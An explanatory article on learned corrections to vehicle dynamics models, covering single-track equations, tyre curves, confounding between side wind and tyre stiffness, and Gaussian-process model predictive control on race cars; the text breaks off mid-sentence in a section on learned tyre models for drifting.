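# Learned corrections to vehicle dynamics models: when they capture missing forces, and how to check

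## The physical model of a car, and what a learned correction adds

A vehicle dynamics model is a set of equations that predicts how a car will move, given its current motion and the driver's or computer's steering, throttle and brake inputs. Automated vehicles run such models many times a second, usually as part of model predictive control (MPC). The controller predicts the car's motion over a short horizon, often a few seconds, and searches for the inputs that give the best predicted path. It applies only the first of these inputs, then repeats the calculation from the car's new position. Because the controller uses the model to choose its inputs, errors in the model affect the steering.

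Because the controller has so little time, engineers use simple physical equations, called the nominal model. These equations leave out some real forces on the car, such as those from side wind and road tilt, and describe others only roughly, above all the tyre forces. The resulting errors appear as a residual, the difference between what the model predicts and what the sensors measure. Many engineers now fit a function to that residual from recorded driving and add it to the nominal model. The fitted function is called a learned correction.

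Learned corrections often reduce prediction error by a lot, but this does not show that they represent the force the nominal model leaves out. Two different causes can produce the same residual, so a function that fits the residual may represent either one, or a mixture that holds only for the track and day of the recording.

### The single-track model

Most nominal models in this field are versions of the single-track model, or bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one wheel on the car's centre line. Six numbers describe the car's state: its position (x and y), heading, forward speed v_x, sideways speed v_y, and yaw rate r, which is how fast it turns about its vertical axis. In a bend, a car does not travel exactly in the direction its nose points, and v_y is the part of its velocity perpendicular to that direction.

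The calculation starts with the tyres. A rolling tyre produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel, and the angle between the two directions is the slip angle. For the front and rear axles it follows from the car's motion:

α_f = δ − arctan((v_y + l_f r) / v_x)

α_r = −arctan((v_y − l_r r) / v_x)

Here δ is the steering angle of the front wheels, and l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the two axles. While the slip angle is small, force grows in proportion to it:

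F_f = C_f α_f and F_r = C_r α_r

The constants C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses, in newtons per radian. The forces then go into Newton's laws, once for sideways motion and once for rotation:

m (dv_y/dt + v_x r) = F_f cos δ + F_r

I_z dr/dt = l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r

The term v_x r appears because the car's axes turn with the car. In a steady bend, it is the entire sideways acceleration. For example, a speed of 15 m/s and a yaw rate of 0.2 radians per second give 3 m/s². In the second equation, the front force turns the car into the bend, the rear force opposes that turning, and the yaw inertia I_z sets how quickly the car responds. The computer multiplies the rates of change by a small time step, adds the results to the current values, and repeats until it reaches the end of the horizon.

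*Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2011 Nissan Leaf that weighs 1,590 kg with its driver and has cornering stiffnesses of 70,000 N/rad at the front and 106,000 N/rad at the rear. With these values, the equations for a steady bend at 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration give a total tyre force of about 4,770 N and slip angles of 2.2 degrees at the front and 1.1 at the rear. At 15 m/s the driver needs about 3.1 degrees of steering, compared with 2.1 from the geometry of the bend alone. A kinematic model, the simplest kind, leaves out tyre slip and so misses the extra degree.

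The stiffnesses in the model describe more than the tyres. Aertssen and colleagues measured the Leaf's tyres on a test rig and also fitted axle stiffnesses to recorded driving. The fitted stiffness was only 42 per cent of the rig value at the front axle and 96 per cent at the rear. The difference includes the effects of flex in the steering system, the small amount of steering caused by body roll, and anything else between the tyre and the car. In *DELTA*, a study of race-car prediction, Holle (2026) similarly describes the fitted parameters of a single-track model as effective values that probably absorb neglected effects, such as the shift of load between left and right wheels. So even a physical model with no learned part has constants that account for some forces the model leaves out.

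### Tyres and the limit of grip

Real tyre force stops growing at some slip angle and then levels off or falls. The standard description is the Magic Formula of Hans Pacejka, a Dutch specialist in tyre dynamics:

F = D sin(C arctan(Bα − E(Bα − arctan(Bα))))

D is the peak force. C sets the general shape, including what happens beyond the peak, and E adjusts the curvature around the peak. B is a stiffness factor, and B × C × D equals the slope at zero slip, which is the cornering stiffness. The formula got its name because it fits many tyres even though its form isn't derived from physics. Fuller versions make the coefficients depend on the load.

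With the coefficients that Aertssen and colleagues give for the Leaf's front tyre, the straight line and the curve agree to within 3 per cent at 2 degrees of slip. At 6 degrees the straight line gives about a quarter too much force. At 10 degrees it gives about 6,000 N, but the tyre's peak force is only about 4,300 N.

Braking and cornering also share the same grip. If μ is the friction coefficient and F_z the load on the tyre, then the lengthwise force F_x and the sideways force F_y obey, roughly,

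F_x² + F_y² ≤ (μ F_z)²

Engineers call this the friction circle, although for real tyres it is closer to an ellipse. A tyre that uses 60 per cent of its grip for braking has 80 per cent left for cornering, and one that uses 90 per cent has 44 per cent left. Holle includes the rule in the single-track model by multiplying the rear axle's sideways force by √(1 − (F_x/D)²). Aertssen and colleagues leave it out because their test drives involved little acceleration or braking.

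### What the equations leave out

Nothing in the two equations of motion refers to the air or to the shape of the road. Wind and bumps are the two examples of missing forces in Leal Filho and Fröhlich's *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026). The fuller list is longer:

- **Crosswind.** Air pushes on the side of the car, most of all on tall vehicles such as trucks and buses. The basic model has no term for it.
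- **Banking.** On a road that tilts sideways by an angle θ, gravity adds g sin θ to the sideways acceleration. Holle includes this term because oval race tracks have steep banks, but it counts on ordinary roads too. A tilt of 2 degrees, about what lets rain run off, amounts to some 510 N on a 1,500 kg car.
- **Bumps.** The model has no vertical motion. A bump that unloads a wheel for a moment changes the real grip and leaves the predicted grip as it was.
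- **Load transfer.** Braking moves load to the front wheels, and cornering moves it to the outer ones. Grip grows more slowly than load, so an unequally loaded pair of tyres grips less than an equally loaded pair. On the Leaf's coefficients, moving 2,000 N from the inner front tyre to the outer one costs the pair about 3 per cent of its peak force. A single-track model can include the front-to-rear shift, but it has no left and right wheels to shift load between.
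- **Tyre temperature, pressure and wear.** These change the tyre curve itself. In *SPLIT* (2026), a correction method for automated cars, the learned part has the job of making up for changes in temperature, pressure and road surface.
- **Actuator delay.** A steering command takes time to reach the wheels. At 20 m/s, a tenth of a second is two metres of road.

### Where simple models fail on a real car

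How much the omissions matter depends on how hard the car corners. In *Model Validity in Observers*, Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025) tested this with recordings of an Audi A6 estate on city streets in Braunschweig and on a test track, where the car reached a sideways acceleration of about 1 g. They compared four models on 28 recordings totalling about 45 minutes. At every sample, they set each model to the measured state, let it predict 0.02 seconds ahead, and compared the result with the next measurement. The test is open-loop, meaning the predictions don't affect the car, and restarting at each sample keeps errors from accumulating.

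In all four models the errors jumped between a recording that peaked at 4.1 m/s² and the next one up, which peaked at 4.9. Bou Ghosn and colleagues put the boundary at 0.5 g, a round figure for somewhere in that gap. The mean errors in sideways speed, in metres per second, were these:

| Model | Recordings below 0.5 g | Recordings above 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| Single-track, linear tyres | 0.020 | 0.038 |
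| Single-track, Dugoff tyres (a simpler curve with few parameters) | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Single-track, Magic Formula | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Four wheels, Magic Formula | 0.012 | 0.018 |

The tyre curve matters far more here than the number of wheels. The yaw rate hardly changed across the boundary, so a test of yaw rate alone would have missed most of the problem. The deterioration in hard cornering is probably worse than the table shows, because each figure averages over whole recordings, and a recording with one hard bend also includes a lot of gentle driving.

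These small velocity errors imply large force errors. An error of 0.013 m/s over 0.02 seconds is an acceleration error of 0.65 m/s², or about 1,000 N on a car of the Audi's weight, even with a sophisticated tyre model in gentle driving. Some of this must be sensor noise, which is magnified when divided by such a short time step. A correction trained on one-step residuals is therefore trained partly on noise.

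Aertssen and colleagues found that a more elaborate tyre model does not always predict better. They predicted five seconds ahead instead of a fiftieth of a second. In most of their manoeuvres, linear tyres and the Magic Formula did equally well. On a circle at about 6 m/s², which is above the 0.5 g boundary, the linear tyres did better. Their typical sideways error was 0.46 m, against 0.68 m for the Magic Formula and 2.94 m for the kinematic model. Both tyre models predicted too wide a path, and the Magic Formula predicted the wider of the two because it gives less force at high slip. Aertssen and colleagues attribute these errors to tyre coefficients that assume the same friction on the road as on the test rig, and to leaving out the flex of the steering. The two studies used different cars and very different horizons, so they do not really conflict. But 0.5 g is better read as the point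 where a simple model needs checking, since a more elaborate model is not necessarily more accurate above it.

### Three places to put the learning

The most direct method adds a learned term to the model's output:

next state = nominal prediction + g(inputs)

In *Interactive Semi-Parametric On-Track Learning for Vehicle Dynamics in Autonomous Racing* (2026), g is a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a prediction with an uncertainty. It corrects only sideways speed and yaw rate, where the nominal error is largest, and its inputs are the current sideways speed, yaw rate, steering angle and acceleration. *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless* (2026) describes a version for a student racing competition that uses a kinematic nominal model and residuals from earlier runs. It also corrects only velocities, because position and heading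 follow from them. An output term has no physical meaning, so it can account for any missing effect, but its value doesn't show which effects it has accounted for.

Engineers can also replace one component of the physics, usually the tyre model, with a neural network and leave Newton's equations as they are. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, that fitting a classical tyre model takes extensive data from costly test machines, whereas a neural network can learn tyre forces from driving. Keeping Newton's equations partly guards against nonsensical predictions, but the learned tyre forces can still include the effect of wind. Together, the front and rear axle forces can produce any combination of sideways force and yaw moment, so they can reproduce the effect of any gust, at least up to the limit of grip.

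A third option keeps all the equations and learns their coefficients. A network takes a short history of the car's motion and outputs values for coefficients such as stiffness and peak force, which may change from moment to moment. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) contrasts learned coefficients with learned corrections, and notes that Deep Dynamics, a racing model, learns coefficients within physical bounds. *CAPE* (2026), a study that tests controllers on learned vehicle models, reports larger tracking errors for single-track models with fixed coefficients than for its learned model under the same controllers. Engineers can also interpret the coefficients directly. They can see, for example, that the estimated front stiffness has dropped by a tenth, though the front tyres may not actually have become softer.

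Many recent models combine these methods. *DynSSM* (2026) pairs bounded coefficients with an output term, and warns that models that rely heavily on a residual can be sensitive when a controller evaluates them repeatedly. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) describes a system with all three: identified parameters, a learned tyre correction and an output residual, which starts at zero so that training begins from pure physics. A more flexible model can absorb the same error in more places, and training only for accurate prediction does not favour the correct one.

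### Errors of the car and disturbances from outside

It helps to split the residual e into two parts:

e = h(state, inputs) + w(t)

The first part, h, depends on what the car is doing. It includes errors from a wrong tyre curve or a missing load transfer, because these recur whenever the speed, slip and steering are the same. The second part, w, comes from outside the car. For example, a gust can be present or absent while the car is in exactly the same state.

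Fitted by least squares, a correction whose only inputs are the present speed and steering learns the average residual for each combination of inputs, which is h plus the average of w. If the winds in the recordings blew equally from both sides, the average of w is zero and the correction leaves the gusts uncorrected. If a steady west wind blew all day, the correction includes that wind as though it were a property of the car. Closed tracks make this worse because the car takes each bend with much the same speed and steering every lap, and with the same wind and banking, so the inputs roughly indicate where the car is on the track.

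Tyres and payload fit neither part, because they change too slowly to count as gusts and do not show in the car's momentary state. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) compares the single-track model with detailed simulated cars in the same steady bend. The single-track model gave an angle of −2.9 degrees between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The detailed simulation gave −1.0 degrees with one set of tyres, −2.1 with a set that had less grip, and −1.5 with five people on board, so no fixed correction fits all three cases.

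A correction can react to such changes if its inputs include its own recent errors. Every 0.04 seconds, Holle's DELTA compares the latest measurement with the prediction for that moment and divides the difference by the time step, which gives an error in units of acceleration. It stores these errors in a small table by speed and cornering acceleration, and it also keeps the mean of the last five. Later predictions use both, with the influence of the last five fading over the horizon. A gust therefore affects the correction within a fraction of a second. DELTA cannot forecast the next gust, and it cannot distinguish errors caused by wind, tyres or a sensor fault. Holle notes that measurement errors go into the table along with model errors, and that DELTA corrects both alike.

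Models of flying robots, for which wind is the main disturbance, often use separate terms for the vehicle's own model error and for outside forces. *HDVIO2.0* (2025), a system that estimates a quadrotor's motion, defines its learned residual as the model error when no outside disturbance acts. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) combines a physics model, a learned residual, and an online estimate of the time-varying remainder. However, a term labeled "wind" may also contain model error. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) reports simulated flights in which an observer estimated the wind from the vehicle's motion, using a model with a calibration error. Success fell when only the observer had the error and recovered when the prediction model had the same error. The wind estimate included compensation for the calibration error, so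 it was useful only with a prediction model that shared that error.

### Wind or tyres: an illustration

In this made-up example, a 1,500 kg car takes a left-hand bend. The nominal model computes 4,500 N of sideways force from the measured slip angles, enough for a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². The sensors measure only 2.6 m/s², which corresponds to 3,900 N, or 600 N less than the model computes.

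A side wind from the left explains it. The force of the air is ½ρAcv². With an air density ρ of 1.2 kg/m³, a side area A of 4 m² and a coefficient c of 1, a wind speed v of about 16 m/s gives 600 N. That is a strong but plausible wind. A simulation in *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020), a study of steering assistance, applies a side-wind force of 1,200 N at 15 m/s. The fixed coefficient is the crudest part of the calculation, because the real coefficient varies with the angle of the air stream. In wind-tunnel tests of a model truck, *Drag reduction via separation control using plasma actuators* (2025) records a side-force coefficient that rises from zero to about 1 as that angle goes from 0 to 8 degrees.

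Softer tyres would explain the deficit just as well. If both axles are about 13 per cent less stiff than the model assumes, the same slip angles yield 3,900 N. The measurements from this one bend don't favour either explanation, and they also fit any combination that accounts for the full deficit, such as 300 N of wind force and tyres 7 per cent less stiff than assumed.

Other manoeuvres do separate them. Suppose the wind keeps blowing from the left:

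| Manoeuvre | Residual if the cause is wind | Residual if the cause is softer tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 600 N to the right | 600 N to the right |
| Straight road | 600 N to the right | none |
| Right bend | 600 N to the right | 600 N to the left |

On a straight road, a driver in a side wind has to steer slightly into it to stay in lane. The tyres then run at a small slip angle, from which the nominal model predicts a force of 600 N to the left, but the car goes straight. Without wind, soft tyres on a straight road have no slip angle and so no side force for their softness to reduce. In the right-hand bend, the wind pushes the car into the turn, and its lateral acceleration is 3.4 m/s² where the model predicts 3 m/s². Soft tyres again give 2.6 m/s².

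Comparing the two bends also separates the effects of wind and lost tyre stiffness when both are present. If forces to the left are positive, w is the wind force to the right and s is the fraction of stiffness lost, the residual is −w − 4,500s in the left bend and −w + 4,500s in the right bend. Half the sum of the two residuals is −w, and half the difference, right minus left, is 4,500s. Banking can still be mistaken for wind, because a road that tilts 2.3 degrees down to the right pushes the car with the same 600 N and gives the same result as wind in both tests. Telling them apart requires a change of weather, a change of speed (which changes the air force but not gravity), or a direct measurement of the tilt.

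A learned correction that attributes a force to the wrong cause can make a model less accurate than it would be without the correction. Suppose wind pushes the car to the right with 600 N, but the correction is in the tyre model and was trained only on left bends. Tyre functions are often symmetric by design; Piccinini and colleagues describe one that uses only odd polynomials for this reason. In a right bend, such a correction adds 600 N to the left while the wind still pushes the car to the right with 600 N. The error is 1,200 N, twice that of the nominal model alone.

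A correction that runs on recent errors can make the opposite mistake. If the tyres were the cause, it still holds 600 N to the right from the left bend when the right bend begins, so it starts that bend 1,200 N out and stays wrong until newer errors displace the old ones. DELTA's table sorts by the size of the cornering acceleration and ignores its direction, so left and right bends share the same cells. Errors from a steady wind add up in those cells, while errors from soft tyres cancel on a circuit with as many bends one way as the other. On an oval every bend goes the same way, so the tyre errors don't cancel, and only data from the straights can distinguish a wind from soft tyres.

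## ETH Zurich's race cars: a Gaussian process added to the physics

Much of the current method for adding a Gaussian process (GP) to a single-track model comes from ETH Zurich, where researchers first tried it on miniature remote-controlled race cars. Racing suits this work because the tyres run near the limit of grip, where the nominal model is least accurate, and because a miniature car can usually start again after hitting the wall. Other groups had already used GPs to correct simple models of slow off-road robots. Race cars are harder because the controller must replan about every 20 milliseconds.

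### The learned term and its training data

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, write the model as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + B [g(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)]

Here x is the car's state at step k, u holds the drive command and the steering angle, and f is the nominal model, a single-track model with a simplified Magic Formula. The learned term is g, and w is random noise, assumed to be independent from one step to the next. The matrix B contains only zeros and ones, and applies the correction to forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate, but not to position or heading.

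The GP's five inputs are the three velocities, the drive command and the steering angle. Hewing and colleagues leave out position, arguing that the missing physics does not depend on where the car is. That is reasonable for tyre and motor forces, but not for the effects of a banked bend or a bump.

Training uses one-step residuals. For every pair of consecutive measurements, the software runs the nominal model forward from the first, subtracts the result from the second, and stores the three velocity errors together with the five inputs. For a new input z, the GP then computes

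mean(z) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

The vector y contains the stored residuals, and σ² is the noise variance. K contains the similarity between each pair of stored inputs, and k contains the similarity between z and each stored input. Similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2), where d is measured in length scales fitted separately for each input variable.

If the GP has one stored point and the noise variance is a hundredth of the signal variance, the correction keeps about 60 per cent of its strength one length scale from the point and 13 per cent at two. The standard deviation is 10 per cent of its maximum at the point, 80 per cent at one length scale and 99 per cent at two. Far from the data, the prediction is therefore close to the nominal model's and its uncertainty is large.

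### Ten points instead of 350

The computing time for the variance grows with the square of the number of stored points. In a simulation study, *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (NMPC is MPC with a nonlinear model), Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017) found that planning with 350 points took 105 ms on average, while the controller had only 30 ms available. They therefore summarised the data at each step through ten stand-in points, placed along the path the controller had planned a moment earlier. The new plan usually lies close to the old one, so the approximation is good near the new path. Planning time fell to 12 ms.

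Each parameter of the simulated car differed at random from the nominal model by up to 15 per cent. The car lapped in 9.45 s without learning, 8.67 s with the full GP and 8.76 s with a GP reduced to ten points. A controller that used the true equations lapped in 8.64 s.

The full GP also had a smaller one-step error than the controller with the true equations, 0.09 against 0.18. Running the true equations in discrete time steps introduces a numerical error, and the GP had learned to correct part of it. So the correction in this study was useful, even though part of it did not represent a force.

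### How uncertainty narrows the track

The controller uses the GP's variance to decide how close to the edge it may plan. Each predicted position comes with a covariance matrix Σ, which grows along the horizon as the uncertainty of one step feeds into the next. If r is half the width of the track, the planned path has to stay within

r − √(χ² λ_max(Σ))

of the centre line. λ_max is the variance in the most uncertain direction, and χ² sets how cautious the controller is. An unfamiliar manoeuvre gives a large variance, which makes the track narrower for the planner. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, Hewing and colleagues had the controller aim for a pitch angle it had no data on. It planned with a margin to the safety limit, whereas a controller with a linear model and no learning broke the limit at both changes of target.

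On the miniature cars, Hewing and colleagues set χ² to 1, or one standard deviation. In two dimensions, this guarantees only a 39 per cent chance of being inside the track at a given step. The real chance is higher, about 84 per cent when the edge is nearly straight, because a car near one edge can leave only on that side. They also narrowed the track for only the first 20 of the 30 predicted steps, or 0.4 of 0.6 seconds. These settings are sensible for a race, where the controller replans 50 times a second and rarely carries out a risky plan to its end. They fall far short of a safety guarantee, and Hewing and colleagues say that their approximations give up strict guarantees for faster computation.

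### Results on the miniature and full-size cars

The miniature car first drove 20 laps with the nominal controller and hit the track boundary several times. The researchers trained the GP on 325 points from those laps, then ran another 20 laps.

| | Nominal controller | With GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Best lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
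| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap improved by 0.71 s, almost 7 per cent, and the best lap by 4 per cent, so much of the gain came from avoiding bad laps. The 7 per cent can't be attributed to the GP model alone, because the two runs differed in other ways. Only the GP controller kept a margin to the track edge. The nominal controller also missed its deadline at nearly a quarter of the steps, mainly because it kept making large changes to its plan, and Hewing and colleagues acknowledge that its model was poorly tuned to begin with.

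On the real car, the controller applied the GP's mean correction to only two of the three velocities in the equation. It ignored the correction for sideways speed because that speed is hard to estimate on these cars and its error was small.

*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (Kabzan, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2019) applied the method to a full-size car from AMZ, ETH's student racing team. The software updated the model as the car drove, scoring each new measurement by how much information it added and keeping a dictionary of 300 points. The paper reports that lap times fell by 10 per cent and that the car still drove safely. The test used one car, alone on a closed track, and the team timed it on the same track where the model learned.

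A better lap time is evidence of a better model, because it comes from a closed-loop test in which bad predictions would have caused bad driving. But lap time also depends on much else, including how the controller is tuned. Fröhlich, Küttel and colleagues (2021) separated some of these influences in *Model Learning and Contextual Controller Tuning for Autonomous Racing*, using another set of miniature cars at ETH. With the nominal model, the car repeatedly bumped into the boundary. Adding a learned correction while keeping the same controller settings stopped this but did not improve the lap time. The lap time fell, by well over a second, only when they also made the controller more aggressive. Without the correction, the aggressive settings made the car crash.

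Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing*, use a GP with five inputs of the same kind, but also use the learned model to recompute the racing line for the whole lap. They report lap times up to 20.7 per cent better than a nominal baseline. Some of that improvement comes from the new racing line rather than the GP correction.

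The fall in one-step error is more direct evidence about the model. It shows that the GP predicts the residual well in conditions like those in its training data. But the test covers only 20 milliseconds at a time and does not identify the cause of the residual.

### Confident and wrong

Once the noise level and length scales are fitted, the GP's variance depends only on where the stored inputs lie, not on the measured residuals y. The GP's uncertainty therefore measures distance from past data. It is large for a bend the car has never taken at that speed and small for a bend it takes every lap, even if the weather changes.

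Suppose the 1,500 kg car from the earlier example has a GP trained on a calm day and now meets the 600 N side wind. The wind changes the car's sideways acceleration by 0.4 m/s², which changes its sideways velocity by 0.008 m/s over a 20 ms step. Speed, yaw rate and steering angle stay close to their calm-day values. The GP therefore returns nearly the same correction and uncertainty as on a calm day, and the controller keeps the same margin to the edge.

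Extra data from the same conditions reduces the GP's uncertainty without removing the errors those conditions cause. If n stored points share the same inputs, the standard deviation of the GP's estimate shrinks roughly as σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. After 100 passes through a bend in a steady wind, it is about a tenth of the noise level, but the estimate still includes the effect of the wind.

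The approximation also treats the GP's error at each step as independent of the one before, so errors partly cancel over the horizon. Over 30 steps, independent errors in velocity add up to about 5.5 times the error of a single step (the square root of 30). A steady wind pushes the same way at every step, so its effect adds up to 30 times that of a single step, ignoring the opposing force from the tyres. Even a noise level that covers the wind's effect on one step would therefore understate the drift over the whole plan.

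Recording data in varied weather helps somewhat. The fitting then finds a higher noise level, but this is a single number for each velocity, so the controller also becomes more cautious in still air. A correction that keeps updating from its latest errors, which a racing team needs on an unfamiliar track, stays wrong for less time. Capping the size of the correction at runtime would limit the harm when it is wrong.

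### From five inputs to three

A GP with five inputs also needs a lot of data. Ten settings per input give 100,000 combinations, too many to cover by driving. *Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the inputs to three, which leaves 1,000 combinations.

Their argument starts by dividing the nominal model into parts that stay the same and parts that vary. Mass, axle distances, yaw inertia and air drag stay the same, and the engineers measure them. Tyre forces vary with the road and the state of the tyres. If all of the error lies in the tyre forces and the steering angle is small, the errors in acceleration are

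forward: (ΔF_xf + ΔF_xr) / m

sideways: (ΔF_yf + ΔF_yr) / m

yaw: (l_f ΔF_yf − l_r ΔF_yr) / I_z

where Δ marks the difference between the real force and the modelled one, x and y mean lengthwise and sideways, and f and r mean front and rear. In the nominal model, sideways force depends on slip angle and lengthwise force on drive torque, and the two compete for the same grip. The errors should therefore depend on the front slip angle, the rear slip angle and the torque, and these are the GP's three inputs.

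Li and colleagues use physical limits on the inputs to define the region where the correction is supposed to work. The combined force on each axle must stay inside an ellipse, a version of the friction circle. Neither slip angle may exceed a maximum, which keeps the tyres short of saturation. The difference between the two slip angles is also limited, because beyond a certain point increasing it adds no lateral acceleration. The software discards data from outside this region, and the MPC penalises plans that leave it.

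The label "valid" is a little too strong, because the region marks where the training data should be, and a correction inside it can still be wrong. The division also assumes that the fixed parts stay fixed. Five passengers would change the mass and inertia, and the resulting error would be treated as a tyre error in this model.

In simulation, on a 2.3 km track, the lap time fell from 119.6 to 104.9 s over five laps of learning with only 100 stored points. In the last lap, the GP cut the one-step error in sideways speed from 0.106 to 0.017 m/s. Li and colleagues then tested a real car on a concrete track, limiting it to 10 m/s and half of the available grip. Each controller drove one lap. With the GP, the lap time fell from 136.4 to 131.4 s and the error in sideways speed from 0.044 to 0.016 m/s. The highest lateral acceleration was 0.47 g, just below the point where Bou Ghosn and colleagues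 found that the simple models get worse. The real-car test is good evidence that three inputs are enough for moderate driving, but it doesn't test them near the limit.

### SPLIT: many small GPs

The same group at Tsinghua University in Beijing went closer to the limit with *SPLIT* (February 2026). It keeps the three inputs and divides the valid region into small boxes, each about 1.1 degrees wide in front and rear slip angle and covering a slice of drive torque. Each box has its own GP with at most ten data points, and predictions combine all the GPs, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty. A new measurement changes only the box it falls into, so an update takes under 0.2 ms. The group also ran the earlier method of Kabzan and colleagues, which updates the whole data set at once. Its update time grew with the data set to more than 20 seconds, and after ten simulated laps it had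 stored 361 points, compared with SPLIT's 4,151. SPLIT reduced the lap time from 109.35 s without learning to 98.6 s, while the older method's best was 104.75 s.

Ten laps of learning cut a real electric test car's lap time from 60.12 to 55.72 s, or 7 per cent, on a 579-metre concrete track with a speed limit of 15 m/s. The peak lateral acceleration rose from 0.68 to 0.80 g. The nominal model has no term for the cornering grip lost under braking, and the learned correction made up for much of this omission.

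SPLIT's performance on manoeuvres it had not practised is more persuasive than its lap times. Using less than a minute of racing data, it drove the car through a standard obstacle-avoidance course at 10 m/s without touching a cone. It also completed an emergency stop, braking from 14 to 5 m/s within 20 metres while changing lanes. The nominal controller failed both manoeuvres and lost control of the car in the emergency stop. A correction overfitted to the race track would probably not have worked on these manoeuvres. However, each controller attempted each manoeuvre only once, always on the same kind of dry surface, so the tests could not separate a tyre error from anything else that stayed constant.

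*SPLIT* also compares three inputs with five directly, but the result is hard to use because the paper contradicts itself. The five-input version had the smaller errors according to the text, but the larger errors according to the figure caption and the rest of the argument. A label was probably swapped.

A less obvious weakness lies in the rule for choosing data. SPLIT scores a new point by

γ = k(z, z) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

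which is the variance formula without the noise. It contains the inputs and no residuals. Suppose the road turns wet and the car arrives at a slip angle and torque it already knows well. The new residual may be completely different from the stored ones, but its score is close to zero, so the software tends to throw it away and keep the dry data. In the real-car test, the number of updates per lap fell from 700 in the first lap to 85 in the tenth. That is what one wants while conditions hold. But SPLIT is meant to keep up with changing tyres and roads, and in every one of the real-car tests it started with no data or with data from the same surface. None of them made it unlearn something.

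### Why slip angles are easier to check than speeds

With speed, yaw rate and steering as inputs, an engineer who looks at a correction has little to compare it with. With slip angles, it can be turned into tyre forces. Let a be the correction to sideways acceleration and q the correction to yaw acceleration. The equations of Li and colleagues then give

ΔF_yf = (l_r m a + I_z q) / (l_f + l_r)

ΔF_yr = (l_f m a − I_z q) / (l_f + l_r)

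For the 1,500 kg car with its centre of gravity midway between the axles, a correction of −0.4 m/s² with no yaw correction means 300 N less force at each axle. The engineer can compare that with a tyre test, or check whether the corrected force exceeds what the road could supply.

The shape of the curve also helps identify the source of the error, because the earlier comparison of left bends, right bends and straight road now fits into one plot. Soft tyres give a force error that passes close to zero at zero slip, whereas a steady side wind on a straight test road shifts the whole curve. On a closed circuit the car turns through every compass heading in a lap, so the same wind appears as scatter, and plotting the leftover error against heading would reveal it. This works better with three inputs than with five, because a model that can only express tyre errors leaves more of the other errors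 uncorrected. The separation is imperfect, since the correction still includes any wind that happens to coincide with certain slip angles.

Fröhlich and colleagues gave the correction the shape of a tyre curve. They assumed that the main error was in the peak forces of the front and rear tyres, D_f and D_r, and calculated how small changes in these would affect the prediction. This leaves four coefficients to fit, two for sideways speed and two for yaw rate. On laps not used for training, the fitted model had an error in sideways speed of 1.77 cm/s, compared with 1.07 for a GP and 3.85 for the nominal model. Its yaw rate error was slightly lower than the GP's.

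They then attached a 40-gram weight to the cars, about 30 per cent of the cars' own weight, and the coefficients changed enough to distinguish a loaded car from an unloaded one. The coefficients are therefore good for detecting a change but less good for identifying it, because they describe tyre peaks and the change was in the load, which also affects grip.

Fröhlich and colleagues used the four coefficients only to choose controller settings, but the coefficients also allow a further check. An engineer can estimate the error in D_f in two ways, by multiplying the relevant coefficient for sideways speed by m or the one for yaw rate by I_z / l_f. If the tyres are the only cause, the two estimates should agree. A weight on the chassis generally changes the mass and the yaw inertia in different proportions, so the estimates should then differ.

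## Drifting cars: a learned tyre model inside known equations of motion

Fröhlich and colleagues shaped their correction like a tyre curve but still added it to the model's output. In *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023) replaced the tyre model itself with a learned function and tested it on a drifting car.

A drift is a deliberate slide of the rear tyres, with the front wheels steered against the slide, so the car goes round the bend partly sideways. The sideslip angle, between the car's heading and its direction of travel, can exceed 40 degrees. For most of the manoeuvre, the rear tyres are past the slip at which their force peaks, where tyre models are hardest to fit.

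### Working back from motion to force

The researchers had no direct measurements of tyre force, so they computed it from the car's motion. A satellite and inertial unit recorded speed, sideslip angle and yaw rate, and the software calculated how fast each was changing. The single-track model links these three rates of change to four forces, one sideways and one lengthwise at each axle. The test car has rear-wheel drive, so without front braking the lengthwise force at the front is close to zero. The three equations then have only three unknown forces and exactly one solution.

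An exact solution leaves no residual that could reveal a missing force, because any error in the equations becomes part of a tyre force. For instance, the 600 N side wind from the earlier examples would appear as 300 N of tyre force at each axle.

### Two forms of the tyre curve

For positive slip, the curve of tyre force bends downwards until some point beyond the peak, called the inflection point, and bends upwards after it. The more general of the two models builds in only this pattern of bending:

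d²F/dα² = −exp(N₁) up to the inflection point

d²F/dα² = +exp(N₂) beyond it

N₁ and N₂ are neural networks, and a third network sets the inflection points. Because an exponential is always positive, the networks can change how sharply the curve bends but not in which direction. The signs reverse for negative slip. To get the force, a numerical solver integrates the equation from near zero slip to the measured slip. This kind of model is called a neural ordinary differential equation (NODE). The equation's solutions include the Magic Formula and the Fiala brush model, which treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles that bend and then slide.

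Solving a differential equation for every prediction is too slow for a controller. Djeumou and colleagues therefore also used a formula, ExpTanh, whose curves follow the same pattern:

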